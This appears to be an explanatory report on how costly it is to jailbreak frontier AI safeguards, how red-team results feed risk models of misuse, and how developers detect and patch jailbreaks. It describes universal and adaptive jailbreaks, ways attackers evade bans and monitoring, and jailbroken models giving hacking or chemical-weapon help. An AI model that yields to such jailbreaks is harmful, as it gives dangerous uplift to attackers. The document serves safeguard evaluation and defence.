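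Neither the expert's candidates nor the random ones produced a universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet AISI's experts broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round, often within hours. Even if such an expert charged $1,000 an hour, an eight-hour day would cost $8,000, below FAR.AI's floor of $14,000.

The results are compatible because the attackers were so different. FAR.AI used fixed prompts and ordinary access, while AISI's testers could invent new attacks, respond to what they saw, and look inside the safeguards. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive, but they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated adaptive method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

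### Tests that end without a break

The $58 is total spending divided by the number of breaks, but the "over $14,000" can't be an average of that kind because there were no breaks. Tests without a break are easy to mishandle even when other tests succeed. Suppose three teams attack a safeguard. One breaks it after five hours, another after seven, and the last gives up after 30. The two successful times average six hours. But if breaks come at a constant rate, the correct estimate is the total time divided by the number of breaks, 42 / 2, or 21 hours. Ignoring the team that gave up would make the safeguard look more than three times weaker than the evidence suggests.

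If no attack succeeds, testers can estimate only a lower limit on the expected cost of breaking the safeguard. Timm and colleagues do this with the same rule of three that gives the 3/n bound. If none of 1,000 random candidates works, the true share that work is probably no higher than three in 1,000, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 of them. Multiplying this by the cost per candidate gives a lower limit of $14,200.

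FAR.AI reports the same $14,200 floor in every domain where it found no break, including biology for Grok and Gemini. This figure mostly reflects how much FAR.AI searched, and a larger search that found no break would have produced a higher floor. It therefore doesn't show that Fable 5's biology safeguards are as strong as its cyber safeguards, or that Grok's biology safeguards are as strong as Fable 5's.

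The floor also applies only to the average attacker. Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker will have to spend if a jailbreak exists, but their formula calculates an expected cost, and some attackers will spend less. If the average cost were exactly $14,200 and every dollar had the same chance of success, an attacker with $1,420 would succeed about 10% of the time. A hundred such attackers would almost certainly find at least one jailbreak.

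### Bans, dates and a label for GPT-5.6

FAR.AI's formula does not account for the chance that an attacker gets caught. An attacker who screens 16 candidates on eight requests each sends 128 openly harmful requests before any longer tests, and account monitoring is meant to detect this kind of pattern. The real cost could be many times the usage fees if the developer bans accounts quickly and makes new ones hard to get. Otherwise, the fees may be most of the cost for an attacker with FAR.AI's tools.

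Any measurement of the time or money needed to break a safeguard also needs a date. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of July 13, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, is dated September 1, and OpenAI released Astra two days later. Within eight weeks, the two models that had withstood testing were no longer their developers' newest. The measurements can't be assumed to apply to the new models, since OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had declined in GPT-6.2. They can also go out of date while a model stays the same, because once a jailbreak is published, finding it takes almost no time or money.

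A figure for the time or money it takes to break an AI safeguard is usable only with a description of the attacker, their access and the test for success. Before GPT-5.6 Sol's launch in July 2026, AISI's experts tested its cyber safeguards while able to see the safeguard policy and the classifiers' verdicts. They often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak that left the model's hacking ability apparently intact. Later that month, 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques, sent through the ordinary interface, produced no universal jailbreak. The public results don't show how long a skilled outsider would need with ordinary access and the freedom to adapt, which is the figure that matters most for a public release.

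## Turning the cost of a break into an estimate of risk

Suppose tests showed that a skilled outsider with ordinary access needs 40 hours to break a model's safeguards. The developer still couldn't say whether the model is safe to release, because 40 hours would deter a curious student but perhaps not someone who has already decided to spend months on a biological weapon. To work out the risk, the developer also has to estimate how many people would attempt the harm, how long they would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed.

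Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) combined these estimates in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which is written for a hypothetical developer. Several of these researchers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents their method as one way, though not the only one, to connect red-team results with release decisions.

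### The claim and its branches

The developer in the example has a model that could give serious help if it had no safeguards, so it can't argue from inability. Its main claims, slightly shortened, are:

- C0: The assistant does not increase a class of risks above a chosen threshold.
  - C1: It could do so only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
  - C2: On that pathway, risk stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies.
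    - C2.1: The developer will correct the deployment within a month of seeing risk rise towards the threshold.
    - C2.2: Its evaluations give a cautious upper estimate of the risk one month ahead.
    - C2.3: That estimate is below the threshold.
  - C3: The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is available.

The threshold is an amount of expected harm per year, for instance in deaths or dollars. C0 can therefore be true even if someone jailbreaks the model and does harm with it. A jailbreak defeats this argument if it raises the estimate in C2.2 above the threshold, because C2.3 is then false.

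Clymer and colleagues define a "novice" as a lone person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. C1 lets the developer leave everyone else out of the calculation, so the developer needs evidence that the model wouldn't make experts or well-funded groups much more dangerous. That would be hard to show for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine attack scenarios and found no consistent pattern in whether AI helps low-level or high-level attackers more.

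C2.2 depends on the most supporting claims. The developer has to show, among other things, that the test requests resemble what attackers would ask, that the red team is more capable than the novices, and that the model behaves in the test as it will after release.

One difficulty with putting probabilities on safety cases is that high confidence in the top claim requires extremely high confidence in every claim below it, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The full tree in the example has eleven claims at the ends of its branches. If each were 95% likely to be true and independent of the others, there would be only a 57% chance that all eleven were true. Getting to 95% overall would take about 99.5% for each. Murray and colleagues add that the independence assumption is often a problem. One claim can also fail without bringing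 down C0, if the developer has been cautious enough elsewhere. The 57% is therefore not the probability that the model is safe, but it is a good reason to make every estimate err towards too much risk, as Clymer and colleagues try to do.

### Effort against requests fulfilled

C2.2 depends on a red-team exercise. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of the pathway. Each red-teamer tries to get the protected model to answer them, and the developer scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). Plotting requests fulfilled against hours spent gives a curve for each red-teamer.

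The rules favour the red team so that the curves tend to understate the effort a novice would need. Red-teamers may take the requests in any order, reword them, split them up, and look for jailbreaks on the internet or black markets. They see the score of each submission before they try again. They earn money by succeeding and hold no shares in the developer that might tempt them to fail.

The developer accounts for bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main exercise, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds hours to their recorded time instead of banning them. Another team works out how many hours to add by trying to get past the developer's identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use.

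The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the requests that the red team fulfilled. How the developer extends them can affect the risk estimate more than the measurements do. Suppose a red-teamer spends 80 hours getting the first 40 answers. A straight-line extension predicts 600 hours for 300 answers. But if the red-teamer then finds a universal jailbreak, the other 260 take almost no effort, and the total stays near 80 hours.

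### The uplift model

The uplift model converts the combined curve into expected harm. It compares a world without the assistant ("none"), one where the assistant has no safeguards ("pre", for pre-mitigation) and one where it has them ("post"). The symbols are:

- a: the expected number of attempts per year.
- D: the expected damage from one successful attempt.
- t: the time an attacker puts into an attempt.
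- f(t): the distribution of t across attackers, in other words how many of them would persist for how long.
- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t): the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds in each of the three worlds.
- r: the number of harmful requests the attacker has had answered.
- Q: the number of requests per day that a novice makes when nothing blocks them.
- E(r): the total time an attacker must spend evading safeguards to get r requests answered. This comes from the red team.
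- R: the expected damage per year in a given world.
- U: the uplift, meaning the damage per year that releasing the protected assistant adds.

With the integrals running over all values of t from zero upwards, the equations are:

1. U = R(post) − R(none)
2. R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt
3. R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt
4. p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q), for every r

The integrals give an average attacker's chance of success. For each length of time, they multiply the chance of succeeding in that time by the share of attackers who would spend that long, then add up the results.

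Equation 4 connects the red team's work to the risk. Without safeguards, an attacker gets r answers in r/Q days. With safeguards, the same attacker gets the same answers E(r) later, with the same chance of success, so the success curve on a graph moves to the right. The equation doesn't lower the risk estimate to account for worse answers from a jailbroken model. This is sensible because *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the most capable of the five Claude models it tested lost very little ability under nearly all of 28 jailbreaks.

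Equation 2 here follows the paper's definitions rather than its printed formula, which has p_pre, the success curve for the assistant without safeguards, in place of p_none. This is evidently a slip, since Clymer and colleagues define R(none) as the risk when nobody deploys the assistant. A developer who copied the printed version would subtract the risk of an unprotected model from that of a protected one. Safeguards can only delay an attacker in this risk model, so the uplift could never be above zero and every release would pass.

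### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that an attempt needs 300 requests. An attacker who meets no obstacles makes five a day, so the attempt takes 60 days. Attackers who finish succeed 10% of the time, and those who stop early always fail. Nobody succeeds without the model, so R(none) is zero. Of ten would-be attackers a year, 20% would persist for 60 days and 5% for 135 days.

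Without safeguards, two of the ten attackers finish, and each has a 10% chance of success. That gives 0.20 expected successes a year, or one every five years.

With safeguards that take two hours to evade for each request, E(300) is 600 hours, or 75 eight-hour days, which lengthens the attempt to 135 days. Only 5% of the attackers last that long, so the safeguards reduce expected successes to 10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years, and prevent three quarters of the harm.

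Suppose instead that an attacker can find a universal jailbreak in seven hours, roughly the time AISI's experts needed in 2025 to find one against one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and that it works on all 300 requests. The attempt then takes just under 61 days. Nearly everyone who would persist for 60 days would persist for one more, so the expected number of successes stays close to 0.20.

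To compare these results with a threshold, the developer multiplies them by D. Suppose a successful attack would kill 1,000 people and the threshold is 100 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that take two hours to break for each request would pass, with 50 expected deaths a year, but those that fall to a seven-hour universal jailbreak would fail, with almost 200.

### A cost paid once and a cost paid on every request

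An attacker's evasion time can include F hours to find a method and k hours for each request. In the simplest case, the evasion time for r requests is E(r) = F + k × r. For an attempt with 300 requests, adding an hour to k delays the attacker 300 times as long as adding an hour to F. Finding a universal jailbreak would have to take 600 hours to delay this attacker as much as spending two hours on each request.

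The table adds one more invented assumption, that the share of attackers still trying halves every 37.5 days after day 60. This rate is consistent with the 20% and 5% figures already given.

| What evasion costs | Total evasion time | Length of attempt | Expected successes per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 hours | 60 days | 0.20 |
| Seven hours, once | 7 hours | 61 days | 0.197 |
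| 100 hours, once | 100 hours | 72.5 days | 0.159 |
| Seven hours for each day's requests | 420 hours | 112.5 days | 0.076 |
| Two hours for each request | 600 hours | 135 days | 0.05 |

Increasing the time needed to find a universal jailbreak about 14-fold, from seven hours to 100, prevents only about a fifth of the expected successes. One successful participant in Anthropic's bounty programme reported spending 100 hours, so a jailbreak needing that long is already a good result by current standards.

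The fourth row shows a better use of weak safeguards. A jailbreak still takes only seven hours to find, but the developer blocks it after a day, so the attacker has to find another for the next five requests. The hypothetical developer in the example does this by updating its model and classifiers every 24 hours with any jailbreaks it knows about. This row assumes that the developer notices every jailbreak within a day and that the sixtieth takes as long to find as the first. Attackers who can make small changes to the previous day's method would need much less time.

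Bans also create recurring work for attackers. If each account survives for 30 requests and a replacement takes 20 hours to set up, an attacker with a perfect universal jailbreak needs nine replacements and spends 180 hours setting them up, which is longer than the 100-hour search for the jailbreak.

### Could a novice afford the jailbreak?

FAR.AI's published prices for jailbreaks range from $58 for Grok 4.5 to at least about $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A novice with just under $30,000 seems able to afford any of them.

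The comparison is loose, though, and mostly overstates what the novice could do. The prices apply to someone who has FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone without it, the prices show only which models are harder to break. A novice would have to build or obtain something similar, which might take far longer than the search itself. Any money the novice spends on jailbreaks also can't go toward materials and equipment.

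The $14,200 is also a lower limit. The cheap breaks were all outside biology, although a biological weapon is the kind of long project the example describes.

Clymer and colleagues also set a higher standard for a universal jailbreak than FAR.AI does. They require it to produce the same response that unrestricted access would, while FAR.AI accepts one that works on 75% of a domain's requests. An attacker with a 75% jailbreak would still need another way to get answers to about 75 of the 300 requests, so some of the recurring effort would remain.

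Most importantly, the uplift model does not include price, and its attackers give up when they run out of patience, not money. E(r) requires the number of hours a search takes, and a search that costs $58 in usage fees might take an afternoon or a week, depending on how many queries the attacker sends at a time. The attacker's budget does matter for one of the safeguards in the example, since the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might conceivably spend.

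FAR.AI's prices raise another problem for the baseline, because in the uplift model the world without the assistant still contains every other company's models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that attackers whom one model refuses will probably try others. If a jailbroken rival would give the attackers in the worked example the same 10% chance of success, R(none) is already 0.20, and releasing a new model with no safeguards adds no risk. Each developer's safety case gets easier to make as its rivals' safeguards get weaker, and several developers could all make this argument correctly while the risk stayed at 0.20. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its own framework reduces risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection" (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

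### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the equations. They say openly that some are false, but think that a developer can make all of them conservative:

1. An attempt succeeds only if the attacker puts in at least two weeks.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires.
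5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
6. They aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from any more.

A public jailbreak most obviously breaks the assumption of independence. Sharing a jailbreak raises other attackers' chances of success, which raises the expected number of successes. Dependence alone wouldn't change that number, because expected values add up even when events are linked, as long as each attempt's own probability is right. Suppose that nine of the ten attackers would need two hours per request, while the tenth finds a universal jailbreak in seven hours. Expected successes are about 0.065 a year if the tenth attacker keeps it private, and at least 0.197 if the attacker posts it for everyone to use. A red team whose members work separately would measure something close to the lower figure.

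Clymer and colleagues partly address this by having their red team keep working after the release, with access to anything it finds online or for sale. The measured E(r) therefore drops soon after a jailbreak becomes public, but not when a jailbreak circulates only in a closed group, unless a red-teamer joins that group.

The number of attempts probably isn't fixed either. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI increased risk through the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack, and none of the four dominated. An uplift model that holds a and D constant misses three of these. Risk is proportional to a, so if news of a jailbreak doubles the number of people who try, it doubles the expected harm, but somebody has to guess the size of the increase. Anterola and colleagues suggest that once AI systems can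 carry out cyberattacks at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend on what the systems can do and hardly at all on how many people want to use them.

The same development undermines the two-week minimum. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 also worked on agent tasks, and if an agent can complete 60 days' worth of requests overnight, very few attackers will give up before the agent finishes.

The fourth assumption can be wrong in either direction. Safeguards may deter people beyond the delay they cause, because an attacker who gets a warning may fear the police and stop. Conversely, an assistant that gives encouraging answers may keep people going who would otherwise have lost interest, but the model uses the same f(t) with or without the assistant's help.

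Attackers can also change their requests or stop using the assistant. A sensible attacker would work without it if evading the safeguards takes more time than the assistant saves, but equation 4 doesn't account for this. Suppose the attackers in the worked example would have a 2% chance of success after 60 days with no assistant. The baseline is then 0.04 successes a year. With safeguards that take two hours per request to evade, equation 4 gives 0.05, an uplift of 0.01. However, it assigns no chance of success to the 15% of attackers who would persist for 60 days but not 135. If they worked without the assistant, they would add 0.03 successes a year, and the uplift would be 0.04, four times as high. A cautious developer should keep p_post at or above p_none.

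The last assumption matters most when a developer relies on quick patches. Clymer and colleagues suppose in their example that experts think a novice gains nothing from having more than three requests answered a day, because the novice spends the rest of the day on other work. That is plausible if each question depends on the result of the previous step. But an attacker who expects the jailbreak to stop working tomorrow could ask everything today and save the answers. If all 300 requests fit into one day, the daily patches in the table prevent almost nothing.

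### How long would attackers persist?

In the worked example, the share of harm that the safeguards prevent depends only on the share of attackers who would persist for 135 days relative to the share who would persist for 60. The total number of attackers, the damage and the 10% chance of success all cancel out. If 15% of attackers would last 135 days instead of 5%, the same safeguards would prevent a quarter of the harm instead of three quarters. The higher figure is plausible, because someone willing to spend two months working toward mass murder is unlikely to give up easily.

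Clymer and colleagues would estimate f(t) by surveying threat experts, but the experts have little evidence to use, because successful attacks of this kind are rare and people who lose interest after three weeks seldom leave a record. Murray and colleagues note that for biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. By the rule of three, 20 years without a success would put the rate below 0.15 a year. But this limits only the overall rate. A hundred half-hearted people could produce the same number of successes as two determined ones, yet a delay of 75 days would stop most of the first group and perhaps nobody in the second.

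Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that researchers should measure uplift by comparing what study participants can do with an AI model to what they can do with conventional tools. Such studies would help to estimate two of the other inputs, p_none and p_pre. They can't measure how long a real attacker would persist, since the participants are volunteers who don't want to hurt anybody.

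Murray and colleagues handle missing data with a version of the Delphi method, a structured survey in which experts make estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise. Each expert gives a range as well as a best guess, and a computer simulation carries the ranges through to the final result. In the worked example, a range of 2% to 15% for the share who would last 135 days gives between 20 and 150 expected deaths a year. The threshold of 100 lies inside that range, so the developer can't tell whether the model passes. A single figure of 50 would be less useful because it would hide that uncertainty.

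### Reservations and later work

Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but they advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. They also see a drawback to adding more and more conservative assumptions, since always overestimating risk could mean "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason.

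The method is hard to use when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, because E(r) has little time to build up. The paper leaves these fast-moving threats as an open question. The method is also hard to use when a threat has many routes to harm. The red team's requests then have to represent all of them, or the developer has to pick a task so easy to extract that anyone who fails at it would fail at the rest.

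Later risk models still multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm, but these inputs remain hard to estimate. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year in damage from cyberattacks. To bring that below $1 billion, access restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of its level under public access. They warn that these figures are illustrative, because the effects they assign to different kinds of access and safeguards are their own guesses and the damage total doesn't subtract anything for defenders who use AI.

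For safeguards alone to cut the risk in the worked example to 1.5% of its unprotected level, evasion would have to take about 1,800 hours per attempt, or six hours per request. If an attacker can find a single universal jailbreak in a few hours, evasion takes far less time than that.

Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on biological weapons is too thin to support a numerical threshold. They broke the chance of success down into stages but gave no figures for the number of attempts or the harm from each, which Clymer and colleagues call a and D.

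Those gaps matter less when a developer compares two situations using the same guesses for both. If a new jailbreak cuts E(300) from 600 hours to seven, risk under the uplift model rises to about four times its previous level, whatever a and D are. The factor of four still depends on f(t), but risk rises whatever f(t) is, and a developer can act on that without knowing how many attackers there are. Clymer and colleagues use the model similarly to simulate how quickly risk would climb after a sudden break.

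## Detecting and closing a break in time

A universal jailbreak takes time to use as well as to find. A developer that notices it early enough can block the method or cut off the attacker before they have collected all the answers. A safety case that relies on this has to show that the developer can act faster than the attacker.

### Protection, detection and response

Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered computer-network defenders a way to reason about this. The central rule is:

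P > D + R

P is protection time, or how long an attack takes to succeed. D is the time defenders need to detect the attack, and R is the time they then need to respond. (In the uplift model, D and R stood for damage and risk.)

Schwartau illustrates the rule with a jewellery shop. A hammer breaks the window instantly, so P is zero. The alarm goes off within a second and the robbers expect the police two minutes later, which gives them 121 seconds to steal. When P is zero, the shop is exposed for D + R, and the owner has to ask how much a thief could take in that time. Schwartau recommends assuming that P is zero for computer networks too, because nobody can measure how long their defences would hold.

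People who guard buildings follow a similar rule. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* adds up the delay from every barrier an intruder must cross after first being detected. That total should match the time the guards need to arrive. *PPS Design* (2025), a set of National Nuclear Security Administration training slides on protecting research reactors, also lists "delay after detection" as a principle. A thick wall outside the first sensor adds nothing to the total, because an intruder could break through it before anybody was alerted.

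This is Schwartau's rule with D subtracted from both sides. P − D is the time an attacker still needs after being detected, and it has to be longer than R.

### A jailbreak that nobody notices

An attack on a hosted model has two stages, finding a jailbreak and using it. The attacker in the worked example needs 300 answers and asks for five a day, so using the jailbreak takes 60 days. Suppose finding it took another 180 days. P is then 240 days, which seems like a lot of protection.

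If the developer notices the attacker in the first week of the search, it has more than seven months to respond. If it notices ten days after the jailbreak starts working, it has 50 days. If it never notices, D has no limit and no value of P is large enough, so the attacker gets all 300 answers even though the search took 180 days.

Those 180 days may still have deterred other people. In the uplift model, every hour of searching counts in the safeguards' favor because some attackers give up, whether or not the developer detects them. But a developer can't also claim that it would catch the attackers who persist unless it can show that it would notice them. An attacker who buys a finished jailbreak skips the search, which cuts P to 60 days.

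The search for a jailbreak is probably easier to detect than its use. Someone looking for a jailbreak sends many requests that fail, and the classifiers flag some of them. Once the jailbreak works, the classifiers let the requests through, so the developer needs some other way to detect them.

If a developer can only patch its model or ban accounts, P ends when the attacker receives the last answer. The police could still stop an attacker who has all the answers but hasn't built anything. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues reports the worst cases to the authorities, which could add months to P for a biological weapon.

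### One month to respond

Clymer and colleagues give their developer three policies for keeping risk below the threshold. The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is low enough. After release, its red team keeps looking for jailbreaks, sometimes for months at a time. If the estimates show that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

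They say the month is arbitrary and stands in for however long a real developer cautiously expects to need. They also suggest practising the response before release, like a fire drill.

They test the deadline with a simulation. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace an unprotected model allows. Averaged over many runs, risk rises after the jailbreak appears, crosses the threshold three months later and eventually levels off.

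In Schwartau's terms, three months is the time available and one month is R. If the month starts when the developer identifies the danger, D can be as long as two months. A red team that watches social media and black markets would probably find a public jailbreak well within that time. It might never find a private one, but a private jailbreak raises the total risk less because fewer people can use it.

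The three-month figure comes from example settings, and other settings give a very different result. In the worked example, evading the safeguards took two hours per request, which stretched an attempt from 60 days to 135 and held expected successes to 0.05 a year, half the threshold of 0.10. If everybody gets a universal jailbreak on the same day, people partway through an attempt can collect their remaining answers 2.25 times as fast (135 / 60), so attempts also finish 2.25 times as often. Expected successes then jump to about 0.11 a year, and risk crosses the threshold on the first day.

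The rate would keep rising for two months, to about 0.45 a year, because people would also finish before they lost patience, and would then settle at 0.20. Responding within a month would still be well worthwhile. At 1,000 deaths per success, there would be about 13 expected deaths in the first 30 days instead of four, but just over 200 if the jailbreak stayed open for a year. However, the claim that risk stays below the threshold would be false from the first day.

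The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt or when they start. If the news attracts more attackers, the developer has less time.

### Harms that happen too quickly

A month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days. Clymer and colleagues say a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards quickly enough in such cases, and leave the problem for future work.

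Cyberattacks are the clearest example. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, AISI describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defences, and the attacker was already inside it, so a real attack would be harder. But a developer has less than a day to detect and stop a 20-hour attack, so even updating the classifiers daily could be too slow. Some attacks may need only a single answer, such as the location of an unknown flaw in widely used software.

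Classifiers that check an answer as the model writes it can respond within seconds, but a successful jailbreak has already got past them. For fast attacks, the safety case therefore has to rest mainly on how hard the jailbreak is to find and who has access to the model's most dangerous abilities. The intended victim may also have a security team that can detect and respond to the attack, but the developer can't guarantee this.

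### Ways of noticing

Developers can look for jailbreaks in their own records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that checking each exchange and then discarding it isn't enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI of someone asking about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, where neither question may look alarming on its own.

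The two companies now compete over keeping records for this purpose. Many businesses want zero data retention, under which the AI company keeps none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic has required 30 days of retention since it released Fable 5 in June. In an August risk report that Axios quoted, it conceded that the rule would be unpopular with those customers and could "pose real risks to our business success".

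OpenAI responded with a system called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated checks look for patterns across related exchanges while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only a signal about the type of activity. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also lets customers store the data themselves. It sends warnings to the customer, whose staff review them.

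Both systems should detect more than a check that retains nothing between exchanges, but they may make it harder to respond to what they detect. OpenAI can restrict an account based on a signal, but it can't retrain a classifier on a prompt the customer hasn't shared. Anthropic's arrangement works well when a bank employee's password has been stolen, because the bank can investigate quickly. It would work less well if the people receiving the warnings were the ones misusing the model. In either case, Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still cover all traffic.

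Thirty days of records also cover only half of the 60-day attempt in the worked example. A reviewer on day 50 would find no records from the first 20 days unless an earlier safety investigation had preserved them. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some eligible business customers can temporarily use even Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, with no retention while they wait for the new system.

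Neither company disclosed in its announcement how long its monitoring takes to detect misuse or how much misuse the monitoring misses. Without those figures, outsiders can't quantify D.

Developers can find jailbreaks by paying bounties to people who report them. Bounties work best on people who want money or credit. They are least likely to attract an attacker who wants to use the jailbreak, though a bounty hunter may discover the same method independently. Bounties can also compete with criminal buyers, which is why the developer in the Clymer safety case buys jailbreaks on black markets.

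### Ways of responding

An account ban is probably the quickest response. OpenAI can act against one user of another company's app without cutting off the whole app if the company attaches an identifier to each user's requests. But the jailbreak still works for everyone else, and for the banned user if they open a new account. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", since legitimate security work can look like an attack.

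The developer has to change the safeguards to stop the method. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) tested how well this works when the developer has seen only a few examples of a jailbreak. A language model first writes many variations on the examples, a step called proliferation. The developer then trains a classifier on the variations to recognise the general method. After one example of each attack strategy, the best version cut the success rate more than 240-fold for the kinds of attack it had seen and 15-fold for new variations. It refused modestly more harmless requests.

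The 15-fold figure matters more against an attacker who adapts. An attack that used to work 60% of the time would still work 4% of the time after such a reduction, or about once in 25 tries. A program can easily make that many tries unless the failed ones lead to a ban.

The experiments also began after the hardest part of detection, because Peng and colleagues already had the examples. They list real-time detection of jailbreaks as a subject for further research. Their results are evidence that R can be short but provide little information about D.

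Later work supports the need for updates. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used classifier, caught only 50%, 20% and 12% of jailbreaks of three kinds it had not seen before. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system for updating a classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for its customers. One AI agent writes training data based on a newly discovered weakness, and another checks it. People still have to confirm each new jailbreak before the process starts, because jailbreaks vary too much for automatic detection to be reliable. Most of the harmful subjects the classifier had missed were found through customers.

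The largest developers now make such updates routinely. Anthropic retrained a classifier before re-releasing Fable 5, and OpenAI said it would continuously run automated attacks on GPT-5.6 after release and reproduce, fix and retest any reported jailbreaks.

Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much patching helps. When a red-teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several variants of it and gives each to a different member of the team. The developer can then see how far each person gets before a patch stops them. This would give a safety case better evidence than a list of jailbreaks that no longer work, because attackers will also try to modify a blocked method.

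A developer can also withdraw the model. Anthropic received the US government's order about Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and said the same day that it was removing access for all users. Withdrawal works against every jailbreak, including ones that nobody has diagnosed, but it also cuts off every harmless user. A developer willing to withdraw its model can meet almost any deadline for R.

### The GPT-5.5 fix

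R ends when a fix works, which may be after the day the developer installs it. OpenAI responded to AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 with several updates, but the configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying that the final safeguards worked.

OpenAI had other evidence, reporting that the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its outside red teams had found and verified. This shows that the fixes stopped those attacks, but a safety case based on attacker effort needs evidence of how long it would take to find a new one. The result doesn't show that AISI's testers would have needed much more than another six hours.

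The next release gives some reason for doubt, since AISI expected to find more universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 even after OpenAI had fixed the ones AISI reported. GPT-5.6 was a different model with different safeguards, so this doesn't prove that the GPT-5.5 fix failed. But a developer that relies on quick patches should have the same testers attack the patched system, and treat the break as open until they have.

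### Who should hear about a jailbreak

A developer can also learn of a jailbreak from an outsider, if the outsider has somewhere to report it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that outsiders often have no such place. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

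According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and prefers that users report bad answers through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The experiments by Peng and colleagues support this claim, at least for a first fix. A button for reporting bad answers also gives researchers nowhere to explain how they produced them.

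Even the existing routes limit whom a researcher can tell. Anthropic requires everyone in its model safety bounty to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and participants need the company's consent to discuss a jailbreak even after it has been fixed. OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks has similar terms. These agreements keep dangerous prompts away from attackers, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. D may then be unlimited at the second company, even if R is only a week at the first.

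Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the findings after coordinating the date with Anthropic. But it doesn't pay, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

Some jailbreakers skip these steps and post on X. Publishing a working prompt alerts the developer immediately and puts pressure on the company to fix it, so D falls almost to zero. It also lets everyone else use the prompt until the fix is in place. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak can score zero for discoverability if a trusted person keeps it confidential. Publication is therefore most defensible when the answers are harmless or the developer has ignored private reports, and it is hard to defend for a working jailbreak in biology.

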